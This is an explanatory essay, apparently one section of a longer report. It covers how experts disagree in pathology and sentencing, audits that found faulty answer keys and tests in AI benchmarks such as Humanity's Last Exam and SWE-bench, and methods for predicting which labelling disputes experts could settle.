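Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. They sort breast biopsies into four main groups: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Cells vary continuously, so pathologists have had to decide where each group ends.

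Between 2011 and 2014, American researchers had 115 practicing pathologists each diagnose 60 cases from a set of 240, using one slide per case. They compared the 6,900 diagnoses with those of three internationally recognized specialists, who had each read every slide alone and then discussed their disagreements to reach one diagnosis. The pathologists matched the specialists 75.3% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for carcinoma in situ, but only 48% for atypia. On atypia, 35% of the pathologists' readings were milder than the specialists' diagnosis and 17% were more severe.

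Agreement should be higher than this in ordinary practice, where atypia makes up 4% to 10% of biopsies rather than the 30% in this set, and where pathologists usually see several slides per patient and can order extra stains.

The specialists also disagreed at first. Before their discussions, all three gave the same diagnosis on 180 of the 240 slides, and their first readings of the slides they eventually called atypia matched that verdict 80% of the time. Discussion sometimes uncovered a plain fact, such as a tiny area of invasion that two of the three had missed on one slide and the panel then confirmed. But the researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do. The 48% therefore measures agreement with respected colleagues, which may not be the same as accuracy.

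Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The busier group may have learned to see more through practice. They may also work closer to the people who set the specialty's habits, and the comparison can't separate those explanations.

In a follow-up, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. The last column below shows how often pathologists disagreed with themselves divided by how often they disagreed with one another.

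| Diagnosis | Same pathologist agrees with own earlier reading | Two pathologists agree | Self-disagreement relative to disagreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 73% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | 82% |

When pathologists read a slide showing atypia a second time, they disagreed with their own first diagnosis 47% of the time, and disagreement with a colleague was only somewhat higher, at 57%. Most of the apparent difference of opinion between pathologists therefore also appears when one pathologist rereads a slide. General carelessness is a poor explanation, since the same pathologists reproduced 92% of their readings of invasive cancer. More likely, atypia lies so close to the diagnoses on either side of it that a small change in attention or mood can alter the diagnosis.

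### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgments "noise". Kahneman explains its three forms in Science Friday's radio interview *A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2022), using the example of judges passing sentence. Some judges are harsher than others overall, which is level noise. Judges also rank cases differently, because one is hard on young defendants and another on old ones, which is pattern noise. And the same judge may decide differently in the morning and the afternoon, which is occasion noise.

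Econlib, in a review of the three authors' book, cites a 1977 survey in which 47 judges recommended sentences for the same burglary that ranged from 30 days to five years. The range doesn't show which kind of noise produced it. One way to see why is to write each judgment as a sum:

judgment = item + level + pattern + occasion

If each judge sentences many defendants, a researcher can estimate the level term from the judge's average. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, the same judge has to see the same case again. The HealthBench physicians never graded a case twice, so nobody can separate the two for them. The variation caused by the psychiatrists' differing clinical philosophies would count as level and pattern noise, as long as whoever commissioned the ratings didn't want it.

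Occasion noise can make an item look as if it divides experts when it doesn't. Suppose that in one profession, 80% of experts always label an item A and 20% always label it B. In another, every expert labels it A on 80% of occasions and B on 20%. In both professions, two randomly chosen experts who each label the item once will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If they label it again, experts in the first profession will never change their answers, while those in the second will contradict themselves 32% of the time. If A is correct, the majority of five independent readings in the second profession will be right about 94% of the time, even if one expert supplies all five. In the first, asking one expert repeatedly doesn't improve accuracy because the answer is always the same.

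The same problem affects estimates of the resolvable share. Suppose experts could settle every contested item, but each slips on one reading in ten. Two of them will agree on 82% of items, and the earlier formula, *r* = 2*a* − 1, will put the resolvable share at 64% instead of 100%. If *s* is how often an expert agrees with their own earlier label, the correction is

*r* = (2*a* − 1) / (2*s* − 1)

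Here *s* is also 82%, so *r* returns to 100%. The correction assumes that slips are equally common on all items. Suppose instead that experts are perfectly reliable on 60 of 100 items and guess each time on the other 40. Then *a* and *s* are both 80%, and the formula again gives 100%, although experts can settle only 60 of the items. A researcher therefore needs to check whether the inconsistency is spread evenly or concentrated on certain items, as it was on atypia.

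High consistency doesn't prove knowledge either. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, 751 pathologists learned to score tumor samples for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose treatments. They scored 15 samples on two successive days and reached the same verdict 95.9% of the time at a cut-off of 1%, and 91.4% at a cut-off of 50%. They may have remembered some samples after one day. Even if they didn't, the result shows only that they had learned to apply the cut-offs. Clinical trials have to establish whether those cut-offs identify the patients whom a drug will help.

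### Outcomes that overturned a diagnosis

In thyroid pathology, outcomes contradicted an established classification. Pathologists used to classify the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma as cancer because its cell nuclei resemble those of ordinary papillary cancer. Some of these tumors invade their capsule or nearby blood vessels, and others stay contained.

The review *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with Papillary-Like Nuclear Features* reports that all 109 patients with contained tumors in a study by Nikiforov and colleagues were alive and free of recurrence after 10 to 26 years. Of the study's 101 patients with invasive tumors, 12% had an adverse event within 1 to 18 years. If contained tumors carried the same 12% risk, the chance of seeing no events in 109 patients would be about one in a million (0.88¹⁰⁹). The result is still compatible with a true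 risk of up to about 3% for contained tumors.

In April 2016, an international group of experts recommended a new name for a type of thyroid tumor, dropping the word "carcinoma" to spare patients the consequences of a cancer diagnosis (*Preoperative prediction of non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features*). The World Health Organization took the tumor off its list of cancers in 2017 (*Are molecular tests necessary to diagnose NIFTP?*). *The Overdiagnosis of Thyroid Micropapillary Carcinoma* cites an estimate that the change would reduce diagnoses of papillary thyroid cancer by about 20%.

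Some pathologists had disagreed with the old consensus and proposed names such as "tumor of uncertain malignant potential". Those who called the tumor a carcinoma had described the nuclei correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about the danger. Another hundred pathologists following the same rule would have made the same mistake, and only the patients' histories could reveal it.

Because surgeons had removed these tumors, the follow-up shows that they tend not to come back, but it doesn't show that they would be harmless if left alone. Guidelines still recommend removing them because doctors need to rule out invasion. The new rule also needed revision. A guide for surgeons reports that some tumors that seemed to meet the criteria had produced tiny deposits in lymph nodes. In 2018, Nikiforov and colleagues proposed a stricter version that excludes any tumor with well-formed papillae (finger-like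 growths), where the original had allowed up to 1%.

### Schools with different rules

Pathologists in Japan and the West have long used different definitions of early cancer in the digestive tract. Western pathologists diagnose cancer only when abnormal cells have invaded the surrounding tissue. Japanese pathologists diagnose it from how abnormal the cells and their arrangement look, even without invasion.

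In *The importance of the concept and histological criteria*, 29 Polish, German and Japanese pathologists read 18 slides from the esophagus. Japanese pathologists diagnosed some as noninvasive carcinoma. Most of the Polish and German pathologists called most of these slides either dysplasia, meaning abnormal growth short of cancer, or a harmless reaction. A project that hired experts from only one of these traditions might have recorded a consensus on such slides without revealing that experts from another tradition disagree.

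Some of this dispute is about words. *The Current State of Diagnosis and Treatment for Early Gastric Cancer* describes the same difference for the stomach and reports that it has narrowed since pathologists proposed the Vienna classification, a shared set of categories. Shared categories couldn't have brought the two sides closer if they had simply been seeing different things.

But the choice of rule also affects patients. For many of the esophageal biopsies that received a milder diagnosis under Western criteria, the tissue doctors later removed from the patient showed invasion. A biopsy is a small sample, so the Western diagnosis may have been right about the piece on the slide. The Japanese rule still gave the better warning in these cases, but eighteen selected slides can't show how often it raises false alarms.

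In the thyroid, by contrast, invasion was the better guide, and the appearance of the nuclei suggested more danger than there was. Pathologists can't trust either rule for every organ, so they have to check outcomes in each one.

### Who gets invited

Expert agreement also depends on who is called an expert. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on machine learning systems and found that 51 gave no explicit criterion for expertise. In 29 papers, they couldn't even infer one. Another paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The sample came from a search for phrases such as "domain expert" in titles, so even researchers who advertised their use of experts often did not say what qualified those experts.

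The papers that specified a criterion for expertise usually relied on education, certification or profession. Díaz and Smith argue that this leaves out people who learned about a subject by living with it. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society.

Their main example is a comparison by Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*. Community members from Chicago and graduate students in social work labeled 1,851 tweets containing images, for a system meant to detect aggression and loss among young people involved in gangs. Community members had helped train the students, but the students still missed details of gang interactions that the community members recognized. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* describes employing formerly gang-involved young people as domain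 experts because they knew the local language, culture and events.

If lived experience works as expertise in such cases, people who have it should agree with one another more than outsiders do, and outsiders should tend to miss the same things. Outsiders should also change their minds when someone explains what they missed. A student who learns that a tweet names the writer's friend, who was shot last week, can see why it expresses loss. The label then rests on ordinary knowledge that people can have without a degree. Researchers could also test predictions of violence by comparing them with later events.

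Hate speech is harder, because raters must also decide what the term covers. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) used feminist and anti-racism activists as experts and found that crowdworkers were more likely than the activists to label tweets as hate speech. Programs trained on the activists' labels also performed better. The activists may have recognized harmless uses of words that alarmed the crowd, or they may have shared a narrower definition. Either could explain the better performance, since a program can learn a consistent rule more easily whether or not the rule is right.

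Shared experience doesn't guarantee shared values either, as the Arabic speakers' conflicting ratings of AI responses showed. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) cites research by Sap and colleagues on how raters' beliefs about race affect their toxicity ratings of African American English. If beliefs drive the ratings, two people with the same background may disagree even if both understand the dialect well.

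### Questions without experts

A more skeptical view is that some questions have no experts. Kahneman doesn't defend this as a general position, but two of his examples support it. He wants his film critics to disagree, so he doesn't count their differences as noise. He also says nobody can predict the prices of individual stocks, although many people trust their intuitions about them. He does think real intuitive expertise exists in fields such as chess, where strong players see good moves at a glance.

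If Kahneman is right about stocks, the question has an answer, but nobody can know it in advance. Analysts who read the same reports may agree closely, and more training may increase their agreement, but their forecasts will do no better than chance. Someone who measured only their agreement would conclude that they were experts.

A critic's judgment of a film can't be checked against a later event, and another critic may understand the reasons for it perfectly and still not be persuaded. Kahneman notes that a disciplined procedure can reduce noise in decisions with an agreed goal, such as keeping people out of the hospital, but won't remove differences between people who want different things.

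A second reading would help even here. If the ten editors who split over the condolence letters made the same choices six months later, their preferences would be stable but different, and a developer might want to offer both styles. If half of them switched, few would have had much of a preference, and the developer could use either letter.

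## Expert audits of AI benchmarks

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with an answer key. When strong models keep missing a question, the question may be hard or the key may be wrong. Auditors recheck the question, the key and, for programming tasks, the tests that grade the answers to find out which. Their findings fall into four groups.

| What auditors find | How the grader treats a good answer | Repair |
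|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Rejects it and rewards a mistake | Replace the key |
| Several right answers | Accepts one and rejects the others | Widen the key or narrow the question |
| Underspecified question | Accepts it only if it shares the author's unstated assumption | State the assumption |
| Sound but hard | Accepts it | None |

A wrong answer in a benchmark's key is a label error, which its author or a competent reviewer would withdraw after checking it, as the VariErr annotators did with some of their labels. Experts cannot resolve an underspecified question as posed, because an auditor has to add the missing condition, which changes the question.

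### Sorting a real task

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real requests to fix or improve software. A model receives the request and the existing code and writes a change, which hidden tests then grade. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The request doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails before any test runs.

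To classify this task, an auditor would first check the reference solution. OpenAI reports no mistake in it, so the reference solution is not wrong. Other solutions would also do what the user asked, so the task fits under "several right answers". But the request could equally count as underspecified, since adding a sentence that names the function would make the task fair.

OpenAI's categories show how easily the same fault can be classified in different ways. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the request describes only one. OpenAI first classed this as a fault in the tests, which it called too "wide". In a later audit, it renamed the category "underspecified prompts". Counts by fault type therefore depend partly on whether the auditor would rather rewrite the question or the test.

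### Random samples and missed errors

A random sample can show how common faults are across a whole benchmark. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2021. The experts found faults in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. Subjects differ in size, and the researchers estimate a lower rate, 6.49%, for the full test.

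Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sampled questions. About a third of the sample had the wrong answer marked as correct, roughly 15% were unclear, and 4% had several right answers. Many of the wrong answers were to simple questions, such as what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that someone miscopied the answers from a textbook. A careful layperson with the same book could have caught those errors. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

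The auditors couldn't settle other questions either. One was about the perceived corruption of Ethiopian political parties in 2013. One source seemed to support the answer key, but a survey by Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, conflicted with it.

A random sample doesn't give an accurate error rate if the reviewers miss errors. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had mathematicians review every problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. It then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, and about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

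Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution without solving the problem can easily make the same mistake as the author. When a model reaches a different answer, the reviewer has a reason to check again.

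The two reviews may also have used different standards. Epoch doesn't say how many of the 147 problems had wrong answers and how many had missing assumptions or smaller faults, so the share with wrong answers may be lower than 42%.

### How a filter for difficulty collects errors

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 specialist questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every leading model tested failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered it correctly. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

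A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will concentrate errors, because a model that answers correctly is still marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. The models fail all 50, but only 10% of the 950 sound questions, or 95. The filter then keeps 145 questions, and 34% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted. GPQA Diamond's two-expert check guards against this.

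In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human reviewers and AI. FutureHouse found that about 29% of the questions had answers that published research showed to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

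The exam's makers replied in a revision of their paper. Before release, they had audited a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and audited another 200. Question writers could answer the reviewers' objections. The makers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. If that figure comes from the second sample alone, its margin of error is about five percentage points. After FutureHouse's audit, they commissioned another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%.

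If one dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question, the rate in that review would have been 25%. The benchmark's makers say FutureHouse used a similar standard. So the review accepted more than a quarter of the questions to which an expert had objected. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. An expert who objects alone can be wrong because they lack a fact, just as a lay rater can.

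The makers' other defenses are weaker. They say some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. But if only the contributor has seen the evidence, other experts cannot independently reach the same answer. The makers also say some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which reviewers had to learn before they could judge the answers fairly. A model taking the test may need the same explanation. And because contributors took part in the discussion, the 18% may leave out some faults that they persuaded reviewers to dismiss.

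### A second audit of the same exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, and AI models made eight attempts at each question to help identify possible errors in the answer key. Reviewers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that ran the audit, made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

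The 1,143 includes questions on which only the explanation was faulty, and these don't affect scores. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many faults did matter. If only the changed questions affect the total, then:

rise on the whole exam = share of questions changed × rise on the changed questions

After the revisions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 percentage points on the whole exam and by 38.04 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. The share of questions that changed is therefore 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%. The same calculation for the six other models with published scores gives between 24% and 29%. These scores cover only questions without images.

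Depending on the subject, roughly 70% to 97% of the faults in answers were plainly wrong answers. In computer science, 95% of the faults in question wording were errors of notation, formatting or terminology that obscured the meaning.

Some of the answers judged wrong are debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question is how often the target should accept the draft's words if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips perform the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues treat this as an error and changed the answer to exactly 100%, which follows from the algorithm. But an engineer describing a real run might defend the original answer. The question could equally count as underspecified, since each answer is right under a different assumption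 about the hardware.

### Auditing only the failures

OpenAI chose its sample from SWE-bench Verified differently. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The percentages that OpenAI published correspond to these counts:

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
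|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behavior that the request does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

The first row fits "several right answers" and the second "underspecified question". The 82 faulty tasks make up 59.4% of the sample, but that isn't the error rate for the benchmark, because o3's failures are where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The audit covered 27.6% of the 500 tasks, so it establishes a minimum:

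0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.164

If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the full set is faulty. The audit gives no useful maximum, because the rate would be 88.8% (444 of 500) if all 362 unaudited tasks were also faulty.

The true figure is probably much closer to the minimum, since o3 usually passed the other tests. But passing a test doesn't prove it is fair. The original solution may have been in a model's training data, allowing the model to reproduce the required function name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the request did not explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

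When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each candidate task to remove faults like these. As with FrontierMath, later reviewers seem to have used failed attempts by strong models to decide where to look for remaining faults.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and only those received a full review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

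That estimate is best treated as a minimum, because it counts none of the 445 unflagged tasks as broken. If one in ten of them were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to about 40%. Checking a random sample of the unflagged tasks would show whether the figure needs adjusting.

The filter may be especially likely to miss tests that check too little. Such tests let incomplete solutions pass, so the task looks easier than it is and a model's success raises no suspicion. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

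### Disagreement among auditors

Most of these audits used several reviewers, but few reported how often the reviewers agreed.

| Audit | Reviewers | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14 experts, three of whom took part in the agreement check | Kappa of 0.64 to 1.0 on whether a question was faulty, in five subjects |
| Humanity's Last Exam, by its makers | Several experts per question, with replies from authors | 18% disputed after review, 25% if one objection is enough |
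| Humanity's Last Exam, by Zhai and colleagues | Two outside teams and internal reviewers | None |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers per task | None |
| SWE-bench Pro | Five engineers per task, and AI agents | 74% overlap between engineers and agents on the type of fault |
| FrontierMath | Human reviewers with AI assistance | None |

In the MMLU audit, agreement was perfect in formal logic and almost perfect in college chemistry (0.95), but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Auditors can check a logic question by working through it, but deciding whether a question is too vague is partly a matter of judgment.

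Without agreement rates, readers can't easily tell how much a result depends on the number of reviewers. If six engineers each wrongly object to 5% of sound tasks, independently of one another, 26% of sound tasks will get at least one objection (1 − 0.95⁶). OpenAI's second team should have removed many false alarms from the SWE-bench Verified audit, but OpenAI doesn't say how many objections that team rejected.

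The 74% overlap for SWE-bench Pro is also weak evidence of how much the engineers agreed with each other. They first judged each task alone, then could read the AI system's analysis before choosing a final label, so some may have adopted its explanation of what was wrong.

### What the audits leave unsettled

The 689 questions from Humanity's Last Exam labelled uncertain, about 28% of the total, are the closest any of these audits comes to a count of questions that stayed ambiguous after expert review. But Zhai and colleagues used the label for several situations, including unresolved disagreement between experts, a need for unusual assumptions, and subjects their reviewers didn't know well enough. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions in engineering and the humanities may be uncertain because nobody qualified checked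 them. Zhai and colleagues don't report how many of the 689 left experts divided.

Epoch repaired 92% of the FrontierMath problems in which it found errors and removed the other 12. It doesn't say that it removed them for being hopelessly ambiguous, but even if it did, they made up only 3.4% of the original set. Mathematicians can usually make an ambiguous problem precise by adding a condition, so a low figure is unsurprising and may not hold in other subjects.

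The scores on Humanity's Last Exam give a better idea of how much of its difficulty came from errors in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 got 66.7% of the original questions wrong and 56.7% of the revised ones, so the corrections removed about 15% of its failures. Across the seven models with published scores, the reduction ranged from 11% to 15%. The models still got about half of the corrected questions wrong.

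These figures could be too high or too low. Models helped flag doubtful questions and propose repairs, which may have biased the new answer key toward answers that models tend to give. On the other hand, the uncertain questions probably contain uncorrected errors.

Errors explain a much larger share of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, where 59% of the tasks that o3 often failed were faulty. This is partly because models were already good at the benchmark. As models improve, they solve more of the sound questions but still fail the faulty ones. Suppose 16.4% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and a model fails all of them. Faulty questions account for 28% of its failures if it also fails half of the sound questions, and 80% if it fails only one sound question in twenty.

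## Predicting which disagreements an expert can settle

Benchmark auditors often chose to recheck the questions that strong models failed. A developer with thousands of contested items would like a similarly quick way to predict which disputes an expert would settle. The vote split isn't enough to predict this, because the votes on the methotrexate answer and the condolence letters both split five to five. Researchers have studied several other signals, and the table shows what they compared each one with.

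| Signal | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
| A weaker AI model's internal activity suggests that a stronger model would be confident | The stronger model's confidence |
| Seeing one answer helps a model predict the next | Labels from many annotators, and artificial data |
| A model predicts that doctors will disagree | Doctors' grades, and grades that doctors agreed on in discussion |
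| An answer gets more votes than raters expected | Facts, such as state capitals and market prices |
| Someone gives a reason to expect disagreement | Physicians' grades |

None of these comparisons used items that lay raters had disagreed on and several experts had then judged independently, which is the evidence a developer would most want.

### A stronger model in place of the expert

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger AI model as a stand-in for the expert. Language models write by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Many tokens could follow "Vänern is", but geography largely determines what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in". A model that is unsure how to finish the longer phrase is probably missing a fact.

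The researchers used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorized them. They ran a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on the articles and kept the tokens for which its predictions had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, which is like choosing among four to eight equally likely options. Then they ran a model with 30 or 65 billion parameters on the same text. They labeled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and "aleatoric-like" if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the smaller model's internal activity, without access to the larger model.

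Limiting the test to a narrow band of the smaller model's uncertainty is like comparing only items on which a crowd split five to five. The two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so without this limit the probe could do well just by measuring the smaller model's uncertainty.

Ahdritz and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Within the band, the smaller model's own entropy scored only 0.54. The table shows how a probe trained only on Wikipedia did on several kinds of text.

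| Text | Larger model has 30 billion parameters | Larger model has 65 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The probe therefore transfers fairly well to new subjects, but it did less well in Pythia, another family of models, where the AUC fell from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

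Accuracy is likely to be lower in practice. The test left out tokens on which the larger model was only slightly unsure. When the researchers included them, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter model fell from about 85% to 75%. The test also used equal numbers of epistemic and aleatoric-like tokens. Suppose only 10 of every 100 uncertain tokens are epistemic, and the probe is right 75% of the time on each kind. It would flag 7.5 of the epistemic tokens and 22.5 of the others, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

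A larger model's confidence is also a poor substitute for an expert's knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues did not compare it with human judgments, and they acknowledge that the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge, which are labeled aleatoric-like in their data. A model that had learned the wrong methotrexate dose could be confident about it. Models can also be decisive where people are not, as Zhang and colleagues' AI judge was.

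These models date from 2023 and are much weaker than today's. A stronger stand-in should have fewer gaps, but somebody would still need to check its confidence against experts' verdicts. A developer who can afford to run the stronger model on every contested item doesn't need a probe, because she can query that model directly, or query several and compare their answers.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They took one of the smaller model's guesses at the next token, put the prompt and that guess before a second copy of the prompt, as if they came from a separate document, and ran the model again. They reasoned that a model is more likely to copy the guess when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are reasonable. The method's AUC was 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter one. On Pythia, it did no better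 than the smaller model's own entropy.

### When one answer helps predict the next

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) also gives a model an answer and measures how much its prediction changes, but it first trains the model on pairs of independent, real answers to the same question. When the model predicts the second answer, it can "cheat" by using the first.

Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The coin may be fair, or it may come from a bag where half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time, and the model can't distinguish them. With a fair coin, heads on the first toss doesn't change the odds on the second. With a coin from the bag, heads on the first toss makes it 90% likely that the coin favors heads, so the chance of heads on the second toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

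Let *p*(*y*) be the model's probability for an answer *y*, and *p*(*y*|*y*) its probability for *y* after seeing *y* once. Johnson and colleagues estimate the squared error in *p*(*y*) as

*V* = *p*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*|*y*) − *p*(*y*)]

For the coin from the bag, *V* is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance between the model's 50% and the coin's true 90% or 10%. For the fair coin, *V* is zero. The estimate is provably right on average if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning pairs of answers to which it assigns a 20% probability occur 20% of the time.

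Whether this helps with contested items depends on who supplies the pairs. The table shows what an ideal model would predict for the earlier examples if it had no information about which answer was right or more popular.

| Item | Who gives both answers | Chance of a given second answer | Chance after the first rater gives that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate dose | Lay raters | 50% | 50% |
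| Methotrexate dose | Pharmacists | 50% | 100% |
| Condolence letters | Editors | 50% | 50% |

A model trained on pairs of lay answers would treat the methotrexate question like a fair coin, because one layperson's guess doesn't help predict another's. A model trained on pairs of pharmacists' answers could distinguish the question from the condolence letters. It would only need to learn that pharmacists usually agree on questions of this kind, not what the correct dose is.

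Johnson and colleagues mention experts as a possible source of pairs but didn't test the method on an expert panel. Their main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with labels from more than 50 annotators per image. The model had to predict what share of annotators chose each label. On 5,000 new images, the best version of the paired method estimated its average squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A group of eight separately trained networks had an actual error of 0.053 but estimated only 0.014. On a harder version with partly scrambled images, the group's actual error rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The paired method estimated 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150.

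The method is less dependable when the answers are sentences, because calibration is harder. In an artificial test, a small language model made statements about the digits of π. The researchers scored each statement by *p*(*y*) / *p*(*y*|*y*), which can't exceed 1 in a calibrated model. This score filtered out false statements at least as well as other common methods, but in rare cases it reached about 10,000.

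### Predicting disagreement among doctors

A developer who only wants to know whether two experts will agree can train a model to predict that directly. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, using retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Most photographs had one to three grades. For more than 20% of the photographs, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

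One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen grades differ:

*U* = 1 − Σ *p*²

Here *p* is the share of doctors who give each grade. If half give grade 1 and half give grade 3, *U* is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25, or 0.5.

Raghu and colleagues prove that predicting the share of doctors who will give each grade, then calculating *U* from those shares, overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's medical history. Suppose the photographs of two equally large groups of patients look the same to the model, but every doctor gives the patients in one group a 1 and those in the other a 3. The model predicts that half the doctors will give each grade, so the calculated *U* is 0.5 even though the doctors never disagree about a patient. A model trained on the disagreement itself would predict zero.

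In practice, the direct approach was only slightly better at identifying photographs with high disagreement, with an AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.766 for the best indirect version.

Raghu and colleagues then used a smaller set of photographs, most of which had more than ten individual grades, often from specialists. Three doctors had discussed each photograph and agreed on a final grade. The direct approach predicted, with an AUC of 0.810, whether the majority of individual grades would differ from the final grade. It was also about as accurate as a sample of five doctors' grades at ranking photographs by how far the individual grades were from the final one.

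This is good evidence that a model can find cases where closer expert attention would change the label. It doesn't show that a model can separate the disputes experts can settle from those they can't, because every photograph in the smaller set ended with an agreed grade. The three doctors also reached that grade through discussion, and might not have agreed independently. To apply the method to contested items, a developer could train a model on independent expert labels, then look for items where lay raters disagree but the model predicts that experts would mostly agree.

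Predictions of this kind have been close to chance for long medical answers. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict when HealthBench's physicians would disagree. Features such as word count gave an AUC of only 0.58, and embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, gave 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

Suppose experts could settle half of 100 contested items, but a developer can pay them to review only 50. Choosing at random would find, on average, 25 of the items they can settle. If the predictor's scores for items experts can and can't settle follow bell curves of equal width, a predictor with an AUC of 0.78 would find about 35, and one with an AUC of 0.58 would find about 28.

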